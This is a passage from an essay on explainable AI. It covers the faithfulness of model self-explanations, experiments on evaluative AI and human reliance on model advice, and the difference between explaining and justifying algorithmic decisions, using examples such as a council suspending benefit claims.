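Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations improved predictions more in every family, and the researchers conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the advantage was small. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with its own explanations and 31.7% with those from other families, and for Claude 4.5 it was 30.2% and 28.0%. A model that had seen only the question and the answer could therefore provide around nine tenths of the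 benefit. This supports the intentional stance, since a sensible guess at someone's reasons predicts behaviour fairly well. It also means that a successful prediction is weak evidence that the explanation reports what happened inside the model.

Researchers have begun to train models so that their stated reasons agree with their behaviour. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) describes a method that generates pairs of inputs and scores several chains of thought by how well they help a simulator predict the model's answer to the altered input. The model then learns to prefer the chains that scored well. In principle, training could change either the stated reasons or the behaviour to make the two match, and either change would help someone who has to rely on the explanation.

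### What would make talk of beliefs true

The descriptions in terms of beliefs discussed so far are justified by their usefulness. Some philosophers want such descriptions to also be true of a system's internal states. In 2025, David Chalmers proposed interpreting AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, such as believing, wanting or doubting that something is the case. He calls this *propositional interpretability*. One of its long-term aims is a "thought log", a running record of a system's beliefs, goals and probability estimates.

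In 2024 Céline Budding and Carlos Zednik argued that explainable AI should develop cognitive models, like those psychologists build to explain memory or reasoning. A good cognitive model reproduces a system's behaviour across many inputs and identifies internal states that researchers can change with predictable effects. They thought existing methods usually did only one of these. LIME's formula, for example, predicts outputs for similar applicants but does not identify any internal states of the network to change.

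Williams and colleagues also distinguish the *vehicle* of a representation, the internal signal, from its *content*, what the signal represents. Researchers often call both "features". Separating them shows how much a researcher would need to establish before claiming, for example, that "the network believes that this applicant's income is unstable".

The network must contain a vehicle for the belief, meaning a signal that responds to unstable income in its various forms. The signal should be strong for seasonal workers and people between contracts, and weak for salaried staff with the same average pay. If it responds only to the word "freelance", the claim is wrong about the belief's content. The signal must also affect the score as a belief about unstable income reasonably would. Artificially strengthening it should lower the score, perhaps by less for an applicant with large savings.

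It must also be possible for the belief to be false. Suppose the signal is strong for a teacher whose employer mistakenly paid her twice in March and not at all in April. If the signal represents unstable income, it is wrong about her. If it represents irregular payments, it is accurate, and the error is in treating irregular payments as a sign of risk. The network's behaviour in this one case can't show which of these the signal represents. Philosophers disagree about what determines this, and the candidates include the signal's usual causes, its effects on the output and its history in training.

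Dennett's account requires only a pattern in behaviour that supports predictions. Zerilli likewise thinks that, when we assess a decision, it doesn't matter whether the beliefs we attribute to the model correspond to anything real inside it. That is reasonable as long as the predictions hold. The addition case shows where the two approaches differ. The schoolbook description correctly predicts that the model will answer 95. But if researchers suppressed the signal for the final digit, the model could still produce a number close to 95 from its rough estimate, which a person who adds by carrying doesn't have. A thought log could therefore include "It represented a total of around 92 and a final digit of 5", but not "it carried the 1".

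A claim that a system has a goal needs different evidence. The system should find another way to reach the goal when the usual way fails, as the chess program does. The council's points system would keep adding four points for an out-of-date record even if such records were no longer linked to overpayments. Finding overpayments is therefore the council's goal rather than the system's, and the tenant can ask the council why it chose this way of looking for them.

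## What people do when they are shown evidence

Leslie's definition assumes that once an explanation shows people the factors behind an outcome, they can use those factors as evidence. Researchers have tested this assumption in experiments, and the results depend partly on what they measured. A person may understand why a model gave its result and still make a bad decision with it. Someone may also like an explanation that taught them nothing. Others may decide well with a model's help but be unable to say what is wrong with a decision they want reversed. Researchers therefore need to test separately whether people understand the model, decide better, feel satisfied and can contest a decision.

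### Ten practitioners and a news classifier

Alvarez-Melis and colleagues tested their weight-of-evidence tool on ten people who work with machine learning, chosen at random from 41 volunteers. The ten had between one and 20 years of experience. On a scale from 0 to 7, they rated their familiarity with log-odds ratios at 3.2 on average and with weight of evidence at 0.9. Each took a tutorial of about 40 minutes, then thought aloud while answering questions about a random forest that sorts news articles into six categories. Sessions took 1.7 hours on average.

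Seven of the ten participants struggled with prior probabilities. They spent a third of the tutorial on them, and most then ignored the priors or used them incorrectly, which would lead to the wrong diagnosis in the flu example. Yet participants later correctly answered questions for which the priors mattered. The researchers suggest that participants may have picked up the information indirectly, for instance from the class probabilities on the screen.

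Some participants also confused negative evidence with negative feature values. An article's sentiment score, for example, can be below zero and still count in favour of a category. Two people gave wrong answers because of this confusion.

The step-by-step explanations worked better. Seven of the ten participants accurately answered questions about why the model had rejected particular categories, and one described the steps as a "story of how the prediction was made". Those who spent longer on the tutorial tended to give better answers, though they may just have been more careful. Some of the more experienced participants distrusted the feature groups because they looked automatically generated, but the researchers had made them by hand.

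The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show that weight of evidence works better than LIME or no explanation. Its questions were about the model, such as which aspects of an article contributed most to the prediction, so it measured understanding and not the quality of decisions. Participants also had a 40-minute tutorial first, which a tenant who receives a letter about a suspended claim will not get.

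### Evidence without a recommendation

People who get advice from a model may follow it when it is wrong (*over-reliance*) or reject it when it is right (*under-reliance*). Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues that explanations have done little to reduce either mistake. Many users largely ignore explanations, and an explanation of a single recommendation mostly gives reasons to accept that recommendation.

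Miller's alternative, *evaluative AI*, gives evidence for and against each possible answer and does not necessarily recommend one. A doctor examining a skin lesion might see three plausible diagnoses out of seven. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer, the system lists the evidence for it (the lesion's position on the back, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding) and the evidence against it (the lesion's asymmetric shape, itching and recent change of colour). The doctor can then examine the other diagnoses in the same way.

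The proposal draws on research into how experts decide. Miller cites a 2003 study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixed on one diagnosis did badly, and those who kept an open mind about every possibility did little better. The best trainees jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it.

Miller intends evaluative AI for important decisions that come up rarely and leave time to think. He admits that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too. People may also dislike the extra effort. At a talk, all but three of more than 100 listeners said they would prefer an adviser who commented on their ideas to one who told them the answer, but they didn't have to do the extra work themselves. In an experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, participants least liked the designs that were best at stopping them from following bad advice.

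### An experiment with house prices

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, recruited 302 people online to judge whether the price of each of 12 houses was low, medium or high. Everyone saw six facts about each house, such as its age, its location and the quality of its construction. One group also saw the model's prediction and the weights of evidence for it. A second group saw the same weights but not the prediction. A third, the evaluative group, could see the weights for all three prices but not the prediction. The researchers chose six houses that the model got right and six that it got wrong, and did not tell the participants this.

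Participants stated how likely they thought each price was. The researchers graded these estimates with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a person gives and the result (1 if the price is right, 0 if it is wrong). Lower scores are better.

| | Prediction and its evidence | Evidence for a hidden prediction | Evidence for every price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
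| Over-reliance | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Under-reliance | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Minutes for the whole task | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

The researchers reported effect sizes as r, for which 0.1 is conventionally small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large. The evaluative group made slightly better judgements than the group that saw predictions (r = 0.20) and relied much less on wrong predictions (r = 0.45), but rejected more correct ones (r = 0.25). It also made better judgements than the group that saw evidence for a hidden prediction (r = 0.25) and had less under-reliance (r = 0.39), with no difference in over-reliance. No group did very well, since a person who always gave their chosen price a probability of 50% would have scored 0.25, which is better than every group's average.

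People who saw predictions agreed with the model 82% of the time when it was right and 74% when it was wrong, a gap of 8 points. In the evaluative group the figures were 76% and 53%, a gap of 22 points. The evaluative display therefore made people more sceptical and also helped them tell the model's good predictions from its bad ones. Evidence for a hidden prediction also made people sceptical, but it did little to help them tell good predictions from bad ones. They agreed 59% of the time when the model was right and 54% when it was wrong.

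However, doubting the model helps more often when it is wrong half the time. The evaluative group rejected about 7 more of every 100 correct predictions than the group that saw predictions, and about 21 more of every 100 wrong ones. If these rates stayed the same for a better model, the evaluative group would make more mistakes than the other group once the model was right more than about 76% of the time. The rates might change if people learned that the model was reliable.

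Le and colleagues also asked 95 other people to do the task and explain each choice in writing. On 10 of the 12 questions, people who were shown evidence for every price used the evidence more often than the other groups. Some noticed that two prices had about equally strong support and said they were unsure. But for one house, the evidence clearly favoured a medium price when the correct answer was high, and everyone chose medium. Le and colleagues call this "deceptive evidence". Good showed that even correctly calculated weights will sometimes favour a false hypothesis. When that happens, a display that persuades people to use the evidence will lead them to the wrong answer.

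### An experiment that found no benefit

In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, Kornowicz (2024) asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income. Participants saw 20 facts about each individual, including age, sick days and whether the person ate meat. The cases came from a pool of 20 individuals, and the model, a logistic regression, was right about 15 of the 20.

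Kornowicz turned each individual's SHAP values into pros and cons. People in a pilot study had found bar charts hard to understand, so a language model also put the pros and cons into words. Participants in the evaluative AI group had to click a button to see each side.

| Group | People | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 62 | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation | 77 | 0.173 | 41 |
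| Pros and cons | 64 | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation, pros and cons | 81 | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evaluative AI (pros and cons on request) | 91 | 0.230 | 52 |

The evaluative AI group had the worst average score, close to the 0.25 that always answering 50% would give, but the differences between groups could have arisen by chance (p = 0.154 after correcting for testing several hypotheses). The three groups with pros and cons took 10 to 16 seconds longer per estimate than the other two. Reported mental effort was about the same in all five groups.

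Many participants engaged only superficially with the evidence. In the evaluative AI group, 57 of the 91 opened the evidence in every round, and people usually opened both sides within a few seconds of each other. When Kornowicz asked participants how they had decided, 92% of those without help mentioned at least one fact about the individuals, compared with 51% to 66% in the groups with AI. Kornowicz suspects that people with AI left some of the thinking to the AI.

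### Why the two experiments disagree

| | Le and colleagues | Kornowicz |
|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | Three | Two |
| Facts about each case | 6 | 20 |
| Cases per person | 12 | 4 |
| Model's accuracy | 50% of the test cases | 75% of the pool of cases |
| Bonus | £2 for at least nine correct answers | Up to £6, depending on accuracy |
| Default display | Some evidence visible from the start | Evidence hidden until requested |
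| Type of evidence | Weight of evidence for each price | SHAP values as pros and cons |

The model's accuracy could explain much of the conflict. Kornowicz's model was right 75% of the time, almost exactly the accuracy at which the gains and losses in the house-price experiment would cancel out. Kornowicz would therefore probably have found little or no benefit even if evaluative AI had affected reliance the same way in both experiments. The benefit of ordinary explanations may depend on accuracy in the opposite way. *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) describes an earlier stock-trading experiment in which two kinds of explanation improved performance only when the AI was highly accurate.

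The number of possible answers also matters. When there are only two, every argument for one is an argument against the other, so a list of pros and cons covers both. With three possible house prices, the evaluative display added two sets of weights that the group given predictions never saw, so it could show that the second-best answer was nearly as plausible as the best.

The type of evidence may also matter. With 20 overlapping facts, some of Kornowicz's SHAP values may belong to suppressors, which readers could easily mistake for evidence about income. Twenty facts are also harder to weigh than six. Neither experiment varied the type of evidence or the number of facts, so these explanations are only plausible.

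The default display probably wasn't the main reason. Although more than a third of Kornowicz's evaluative group missed some of the evidence, the group that saw the pros and cons automatically did not clearly benefit either. Incentives are even less likely to be the reason, because Kornowicz offered the larger bonus, which should have encouraged people to study the evidence.

Finally, Kornowicz could have missed a small benefit. With only four cases per person, one bad guess has a large effect on a score, and Kornowicz chose the sample size to detect a medium-sized effect. The improvement in the house-price experiment was smaller than that. But the evaluative group performed worst, so chance would have had to more than cancel out any real benefit.

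### Clinicians with two minutes to decide

Both experiments tested lay people, although Miller had experts in mind. In *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024), Le, Miller and colleagues built an evaluative AI tool for diagnosing skin lesions, but they tested only the accuracy of its models, on 140 images, not whether it helped doctors. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, describes evaluative AI as a good fit for medicine when decision makers have time to explore the options.

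Emergency teams have little time to decide. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, gave 35 clinicians from six health systems 12 simulated cases of injured children. The clinicians had about two minutes per case to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion and whether the child needed neurosurgery. In three cases they had no help. In another three, a display collected the child's vital signs and examination findings. In the other six, the display also gave risk estimates and recommendations at the end, a quarter of which were deliberately wrong.

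With information alone, the odds of a correct decision were 1.26 times the odds without help, a difference that could be chance (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.98). With recommendations as well, they were 1.80 times the odds without help (1.21 to 2.70). The direct comparison between the two displays was inconclusive (odds ratio 1.44, 0.96 to 2.14), so these results don't establish that clinicians benefit from recommendations but not from evidence.

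The recommendations also changed few answers. For 134 of the 408 decisions with a recommendation, the clinician had finished before it appeared. After seeing a correct recommendation, clinicians switched from a wrong answer to the right one only 15 times. Among final answers chosen while clinicians were still hearing about the case, 64% were right in the cases with recommendations and 55% in those with information alone. The two displays were the same at that stage, so the recommendations probably don't account for the whole difference. The information display also wasn't a full test of evaluative AI, because it summarised the child's condition and didn't give arguments for and against each treatment.

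Eighteen clinicians took the recommendations into account and 12 ignored them. One surgeon pointed out that many of these decisions depend on values, not data. Others worried about the legal consequences of departing from a recommendation. The group still preferred information with recommendations to no help.

### Language models that argue both sides

In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) tested a language-model assistant for people who report illegal posts on social media. They divided 450 people in Germany into three equal groups. Each person looked through 12 posts, two of them illegal, and chose the provision of German criminal law that each illegal post broke. One group had no help, another saw a suggested provision with a short rationale, and the third saw arguments for and against several provisions. The AI was right about one of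 the illegal posts and wrong about the other.

When the AI was wrong, 74% of people shown arguments on both sides chose the correct legal provision, compared with 46% of those shown a single suggestion. Arguments on both sides helped most when the AI's mistake was plausible, such as suggesting the law on incitement for a case of hate speech. They helped less when the suggestion was irrelevant, because people were more likely to reject it anyway. When the AI was right, 82% of people shown arguments on both sides chose correctly, compared with 87% of those shown a single suggestion, a difference that could be due to chance. The median decision in these cases took 236 seconds with arguments on both sides and 204 seconds with a single suggestion.

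This is better evidence for evaluative AI than the house-price experiment, because the benefit was larger and Miller was not one of the researchers. But the benefit still depends on how often the AI is wrong. Taking the percentages at face value, the single suggestion would produce more correct reports if the AI were right more than about 86% of the time.

Choosing the right law is only part of the decision, because people also choose which measure to ask for. When the AI favoured a provision that was too broad, 92% of people who saw arguments on both sides asked for a severe measure such as removing the post, compared with 81% of those who saw a single suggestion. The difference may be due to chance, but there was no sign that seeing both sides made people more moderate.

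### How much evidence people demand

Two groups can be equally accurate and make different mistakes. Suppose two caseworkers each review 100 benefit claims, 50 of which the council has overpaid. The first suspends 30 of the overpaid claims and 5 of the correct ones. The second suspends 40 of the overpaid claims and 15 of the correct ones. Both are right about 75 claims, but the second has wrongly stopped the payments of three times as many tenants.

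Psychologists measure this difference with the decision criterion

c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

where H is the share of true cases that a person accepts, F is the share of false cases that they accept, and Z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A higher c means that the person demands more evidence before saying yes. It is 0.51 for the first caseworker and −0.16 for the second.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) used this measure in an experiment with 290 people in the UK. In each of 20 puzzles, participants judged whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. An AI with 70% accuracy helped four of the five groups. The groups were about equally accurate, but their criteria differed. The criterion was 0.19 lower than in the unaided group for people who received a recommendation, and 0.34 lower for those who also received an explanation. It was 0.21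 lower for those who received a recommendation and could explore alternatives. For people who explored the evidence without a recommendation, it was only 0.09 lower, which could be chance. They also took the longest, at 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for those who received only a recommendation.

The group given an explanation therefore had the largest drop. This fits the earlier experiments that Le and colleagues summarise, in which explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct.

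A lower criterion is not always worse, although Benk and Miller call the shift toward one a "hidden bias". The baseline in their analysis was 1.16, which suggests that people without help were very cautious and missed many themes. Whether they should have demanded less evidence depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A false alarm is harmless in a word puzzle, but elsewhere it may leave a tenant unable to pay the rent. Benk and Miller also conclude that expertise does not protect against the shift, because people who knew more about the task lowered their criterion just as much. Their participants were lay people, so this is weak evidence about caseworkers or doctors.

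### What the experiments measured

Some studies combine several outcomes in a single question. *Visible Reasoning* (2026) describes a system that ranks sources by their influence on an AI's recommendation. The 50 computing professionals and students who tested it gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to whether the ranking helped them "understand and trust" the recommendation. Someone who trusted the system more without understanding it had no way to say so. The votes also don't show whether testers chose a better investment or trip. *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a blog post about a paper its author wrote with Ziyang Guo and Berk Ustun, argues that researchers should design and evaluate an explanation for a specific purpose.

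| Study | Understanding the model | Deciding better | Satisfaction | Contesting a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alvarez-Melis and colleagues | Scored answers | No | Interviews | No |
| Le and colleagues | Indirectly, through written comments | Yes | No | No |
| Kornowicz | No | Yes | Mental effort only | No |
| Mastrianni and colleagues | No | Yes | Rankings and comments | No |
| Sekwenz and colleagues | No | Yes | Questionnaires | Indirectly, through written reasons |
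| Benk and Miller | No | Yes | Mental effort only | No |
| *Visible Reasoning* | Combined with trust | No | Combined with understanding | No |

Of these studies, the reporting experiment came closest to testing contestation. Participants had to give reasons why a post was illegal, a skill similar to the one needed to challenge a decision. Two trained coders rated how well these reasons covered the elements of the offence, how deep the reasoning was and whether it considered proportionality. They found no reliable difference between people given arguments on both sides, a single suggestion or no help. The tests also do not support the claim in Sekwenz and colleagues' summary that ordinary explanations can make users' reasons worse.

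People chose the right law more often but did not get better at explaining why it applied. Sekwenz and colleagues suggest that the arguments helped people change their choice but not make their own case. The reporting form may also have hidden a difference in the explanations, because it prompted everyone to mark the relevant legal elements and quote the post.

All of these studies tested people who use a model or make decisions with its help. A tenant, however, has to find out what, if anything, went wrong with a decision the council has already made. Researchers could test this by sending volunteers letters about suspended claims, some listing only the points and others also giving the results of earlier audits. Some of the decisions would depend on a false record or an unrepresentative audit, and the rest would be sound. The researchers could then count how many volunteers found the fault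 and wrote an objection that a caseworker would accept, and how many objected to a sound decision.

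## From explaining a decision to justifying it

A tenant may find no fault in the council's letter and still think the council was wrong to stop the rent money. The entries are correct, the audit was fair, and the chance of an overpayment is about 38%, but the tenant objects that this doesn't entitle the council to suspend the claim. To answer that objection, the council needs what Miller, like Biran and Cotton, calls a justification, which gives grounds for the decision but need not describe how anyone reached it.

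In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) imagine a simple, open algorithm that ranks patients for organ transplants on accepted grounds, except that it cuts red sports car drivers' chances by a tenth. Such a driver can get a complete and faithful explanation of their place in the queue, but no justification for it. Paracetamol is their example of the opposite case. Scientists still don't fully understand how it relieves pain, but clinical evidence and decades of use justify prescribing it.

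In the paracetamol example, the drug is unexplained, but the doctor can easily explain the decision to prescribe it. For an example of an unexplained decision, suppose an opaque network ranks a patient first for a kidney and nobody can find out which features led to that ranking. Three surgeons read her file and agree that she is the sickest patient, the best match and the one who has waited longest. Those are good grounds for the ranking, whether or not the network used them.

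### Leslie's three tasks

Leslie asks public bodies to both explain and justify their decisions, and divides the work into three tasks. The first is to justify the process, using a log of decisions and tests to prove that the people who designed and used the system attended to ethics, fairness and safety throughout. The second is to explain the outcome in plain language, and the evidence definition applies to this task. The third is to justify the outcome. Leslie calls all of this "transparency", whereas Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, uses that word only for how people design, test and govern a system.

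The same three criteria apply to both the process and the outcome. Ethical permissibility covers people's dignity and autonomy, their connections with one another, their wellbeing, and the public interest. Fairness covers the data, the design, the results and the way officials use them. To be worthy of public trust, a system must be accurate, reliable, secure and robust.

To justify suspending the claim, the council would have to ask whether it may stop the rent money of someone who could lose their home, whether mistaken suspensions fall mostly on agency workers, and whether new audits confirm the 38%. Even if the audits confirm it, stopping the money could still be wrong. A careful process isn't enough to justify the suspension either, because a conscientious team can still build a system that treats this tenant wrongly.

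Leslie wants the third task to start from the explanation produced in the second, which is stricter than Miller's usage. The surgeons' defence of the kidney ranking would not be enough, because it doesn't start from the factors that produced the ranking. Leslie's reason is that discriminatory influences can lie deep inside a model, and a team that has not explained the model's outcomes may never find them.

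### What people put in and have to take out

According to Leslie, the more human choices go into a system, the more explaining and justifying it needs. Designers choose a purpose, something measurable to predict, and the features to predict it from, which Leslie calls "translating in". The official who applies the result then has to "translate out", which means turning the result back into everyday terms and weighing the values behind it. Leslie's *translation rule* holds that the amount of translating out needed is "directly proportional" to the amount of translating in.

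Leslie compares two hypothetical systems. The first looks for early signs of cancer in medical scans. Its inputs are mostly voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels, so they carry little social meaning for a doctor to recover. The hospital still has to justify the system ethically by showing that it is safe, serves the patient's wellbeing and does not worsen health inequalities.

The other is the model that scores the risk to children in a family. Nobody can measure a child's safety directly, so the designers may have the model predict whether the authorities will remove the child from home within a certain time. A social worker has to find out what the family's records mean and weigh the child's protection against fairness to the parents. The social worker also has to compare their own judgement and the score with the designers' aims.

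The rule is most useful for drawing attention to the choice of what to predict. Officials decide whether to remove a child from home. If they have been quicker to remove children from poor families, a model trained on their decisions will score poor families as more dangerous, and its features will be strong evidence of what officials would do, but not necessarily of danger to the child.

"Proportional" is used loosely here, since nobody has a unit for measuring social content. The rule can also lead a team to overlook social content that nobody deliberately put in the data. In 2022 Judy Gichoya and colleagues reported that neural networks could identify patients' self-reported race from X-rays and CT scans, which human experts could not do. A cancer detector could therefore learn something about race from the voxels in a scan. Leslie warns that data carry traces of past discrimination, so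 the guide can accommodate this case, but a hospital that judged social content by how the inputs looked would underestimate how much it had to check.

### Good evidence and forbidden grounds

Evidence can be sound and still be the wrong basis for a decision. Suppose the council audits a random sample of 10,000 claims and finds that it has overpaid 1,000 of them. Northside, one district of the city, accounts for 2,000 of the claims and 400 of the overpayments. The likelihood ratio for living there is

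(400 / 1,000) / (1,600 / 9,000) = 2.25

so a Northside address has a weight of evidence of 0.81 in favour of an overpayment. Now suppose that 80% of Northside's tenants belong to an ethnic minority, compared with 10% of tenants elsewhere. If the council suspended every claim from Northside, it would stop the payments of 1,600 of the 2,400 minority tenants (67%) and 400 of the 7,600 others (5%). Four out of five suspended claims would be in order.

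The council could still write a letter that met the evidence definition. It would state the tenant's address, the audit results, the 20% chance of an overpayment and the inference that connects them. Every sentence would be true. But the address is a proxy for ethnicity, and the tenant would lose money because of where they live and what the council has found about their neighbours.

The audit doesn't explain why overpayments are more common in Northside, and the weight of evidence is 0.81 whatever the reason. Perhaps the local office loses letters in which tenants report a new job. In that case the council would be punishing tenants for its own mistakes, and the remedy would be to fix the office. If an organised fraud operated in the district, the council would have a better case for extra checks there, though still a poor one for stopping everyone's rent money.

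British law separates whether a ground for a decision is lawful from whether it is accurate. Under the Equality Act 2010, a neutral rule that puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Proportionality depends partly on the strength of the evidence, but also on the harm to tenants and the other methods available to the council.

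American credit law goes further on age. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender may use age as a predictive factor in a scoring system only if the system is "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound". Even then, the lender may not count age against an applicant who is 62 or older. This prohibition applies even if the lender has excellent evidence that older people don't repay their loans.

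Deleting the forbidden feature may not help, since a model without addresses could recover much of the same information from a tenant's school, doctor or landlord. Sometimes deletion does harm, because a feature such as ethnicity can act as a suppressor variable and correct another measurement that is biased against an ethnic group.

Another mistake is to treat good evidence for one conclusion as if it supported a different one. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted patients' future costs, and was about equally accurate for Black and white patients. But Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, because the health system spent less on Black patients who had the same needs. The features were good evidence of future spending but a bad basis for deciding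 who needed help.

### From a true prediction to an action

Even with permissible grounds and the right conclusion, the council has to decide what to do about a 38% chance. Let m be the loss if it keeps paying an overpaid claim, and s the harm if it suspends a correct one. Suspension does less expected damage than payment if

0.38 × m > 0.62 × s

which means that m has to be more than 1.63 times s. If an overpaid claim would cost £300 before an officer could check it, the suspension is worthwhile only if a mistaken one does less than about £184 worth of harm. That is hard to believe of a tenant who could face eviction. The audit supplies the 0.38, but somebody has to put a value on m and s, and some people would refuse to trade a home against public money at any price.

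The formula also compares only two actions, but the council could telephone the tenant first, or keep paying while an officer checks. The same evidence supports a telephone call much better than it supports a suspension.

Babic and colleagues make a similar point with a network that uses health records to predict whether a patient will die within three to 12 months. A doctor who could explain exactly how the network reached its estimate would still have to decide whether to tell the patient. That decision depends on whether the patient wants to know and how the news would affect the rest of their life.

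### Justification in place of explanation

Babic and colleagues argue that cases like these are a reason to ask for justifications instead of post-hoc explanations. They rely on a distinction from the philosophy of action between a *motivating reason*, which moved someone to act, and a *normative reason*, which counts in favour of the act. In their example, John suspects that he has a blood-borne disease and gives blood because the transfusion service will test it. His wish to be tested explains the donation but doesn't justify it, since his doctor could have tested him without putting anyone else at risk.

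Babic and colleagues argue that LIME and SHAP are meant to give the machine's equivalent of motivating reasons but cannot, because both only approximate the model. Such methods don't produce normative reasons either, since an approximation doesn't track moral considerations, so people have to supply those reasons. For deciding a patient's place in the queue for a kidney, the reasons would include the patient's need, the chance that the transplant will succeed, the years of good health it might bring, and perhaps a rule that race must never count. Babic and colleagues think people can trust a model without understanding it if it is reliable and its results can be justified in this way.

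Their test case is a queue of 100 patients. The first 50 places go to white patients in their fifties who are in poor health, and the other 50 to Black patients in their twenties who are in good health. Tom, who is Black, is 57th. They find it hard to see what could justify this, though someone might try if a fair lottery had assigned the places. They do not decide whether a justification should defend the process or the distribution it produces, and they expect the answer to vary with the context. A lottery might be acceptable for scarce vaccines in an emergency but not for organs in ordinary times.

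Babic and colleagues take their main precedent from the courts. An American appeals judge asks whether the reasons in a trial judge's opinion are sound, and does not try to discover what really moved the trial judge. But Babic and colleagues concede in a footnote that evidence of a bribe would be relevant. A bribe does not make the reasons in the opinion any less sound. It matters because it means that those reasons did not cause the decision.

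Other examples in the paper also depend on causes. Patients can object to the rule about red sports cars only if someone has looked inside the algorithm and found it. In another case, a hospital treats the sickest flu patients first and finds that it refuses Black patients four times as often as white ones. The policy may be justified if the white patients really were sicker, but it may not be if the hospital's measure of sickness missed illness in Black patients. The refusal rates are a reason to investigate, but the hospital has to examine how its measure worked to find out which explanation is right.

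Defenders of justifiability can reply that auditors would find many of these faults without looking inside the model. Suppose a bank refuses one applicant with a credit rating of 680 because it "requires 720", and accepts another with a rating of 670 because it "requires 660". Either threshold would be reasonable on its own, but anyone who compares the two letters can see that the bank does not apply one standard. Comparing letters works well for a regulator who has thousands of them, but the refused applicant has only one. If the real cause was a mistyped income, a plausible justification about credit ratings would lead the applicant to check their credit rating instead of the income on their application.

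There is a strong case for justifying decisions as well as explaining them, but a weaker one for justifying them instead. Babic and colleagues give good reasons for doing both. An institution that has to justify a decision gives others something to challenge, has an occasion to stop and think, and treats the person it has refused with respect. They would require justifications mainly for sensitive decisions and the distribution of scarce resources, and would let people apply for one in less serious cases. They also recognise that institutions could offer justifications merely to placate people, which would be rationalisation.

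### Appealing to a norm

If people must be able to challenge a justification, it helps to state the standard that the decision is supposed to meet. Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer build their account around such standards, or norms. According to *Record Sufficiency*, they hold that an algorithmic decision needs more than explainability to be legitimate, and that the key requirements are justifiability and contestability. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* describes their interactive tool, Algocate, which generates evidence for and against a decision so that people can use norms to contest it.

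Their work inspired an example in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026). A lender refuses a loan, saying that the applicant's debt-to-income ratio exceeds the 45% limit in its credit policy, which it bases on national regulations. The applicant replies that a new permanent job has raised their income. The lender answers that it has to apply the same standard to everyone, and that the limit prevents people from taking on too much debt.

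Stating the norm makes it easier to see that the lender's answer misses the objection. If the applicant owes €1,000 a month and used to earn €2,000, the debt-to-income ratio was 50%. If the new job pays €2,500, the ratio is now 40%, which is within the limit. The applicant accepts the limit but disputes the ratio, so saying that all applicants are held to the same limit doesn't address the objection.

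*Record Sufficiency* compares the contents of a good decision record with the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's layout of an argument. Toulmin distinguished the claim, the data behind it, the warrant that permits the step from data to claim, the backing for the warrant, any qualification, and the conditions that would defeat the argument. Under this layout, the council needs two warrants in the tenant's case. One permits the step from the tenant's record to a 38% chance of an overpayment, and the audit backs it. The other permits the step from a 38% chance to a suspension, and only a law or policy can back that. Leslie's instruction to show what connects premises to conclusions could cover both, but the guide's examples are statistical inferences, like the first step.

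A weakness of a norm-based account is that the norm may be bad. A council could adopt a rule to suspend all claims from Northside, follow it consistently, and cite it in every letter. Someone would then have to justify the rule, and eventually there would be no further rule to cite.

Tajouri and colleagues therefore require more than conformity to a norm. Drawing on Habermas and the legal theorist Chaïm Perelman, they define an explanation as an account of how a decision was actually reached, and a justification as reasons meant to make the decision acceptable. A justification succeeds if it wins the recipient's reasoned agreement. They argue that a system could be transparent, understandable and reliable and still lack legitimacy.

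Agreement is an unreliable test, though. A tenant may accept a bad decision because the letter sounds official, or refuse to accept a good one because they need the money. The word "reasoned" is meant to exclude the first case, but then the test is the quality of the reasons, and the tenant's agreement is only a sign of that quality. Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, have a more modest aim. They want people to be told the rationale for a decision because transparency about the system alone does not enable them to contest the decision.

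The legal scholar Gianclaudio Malgieri argued in 2021 that European data protection law already supplies the norms. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to process personal data lawfully, fairly, transparently and accurately, among other things, and to be able to demonstrate this. Malgieri infers that an organisation must be able to justify an automated decision by proving that the system meets all these principles. The proof could be based on the impact assessment that the GDPR requires for risky processing.

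This defines what a justification contains, but it changes who receives it. An organisation can demonstrate compliance to a regulator without telling the tenant anything. Tajouri and colleagues also read the GDPR as not explicitly requiring organisations to justify decisions. Malgieri's best answer is that the right to contest a decision would be worth little if the organisation never had to defend that decision. Even so, a lawful and accurate system can have a badly chosen cut-off, and the data protection principles give only limited help in choosing a better one.

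### Trusting a track record

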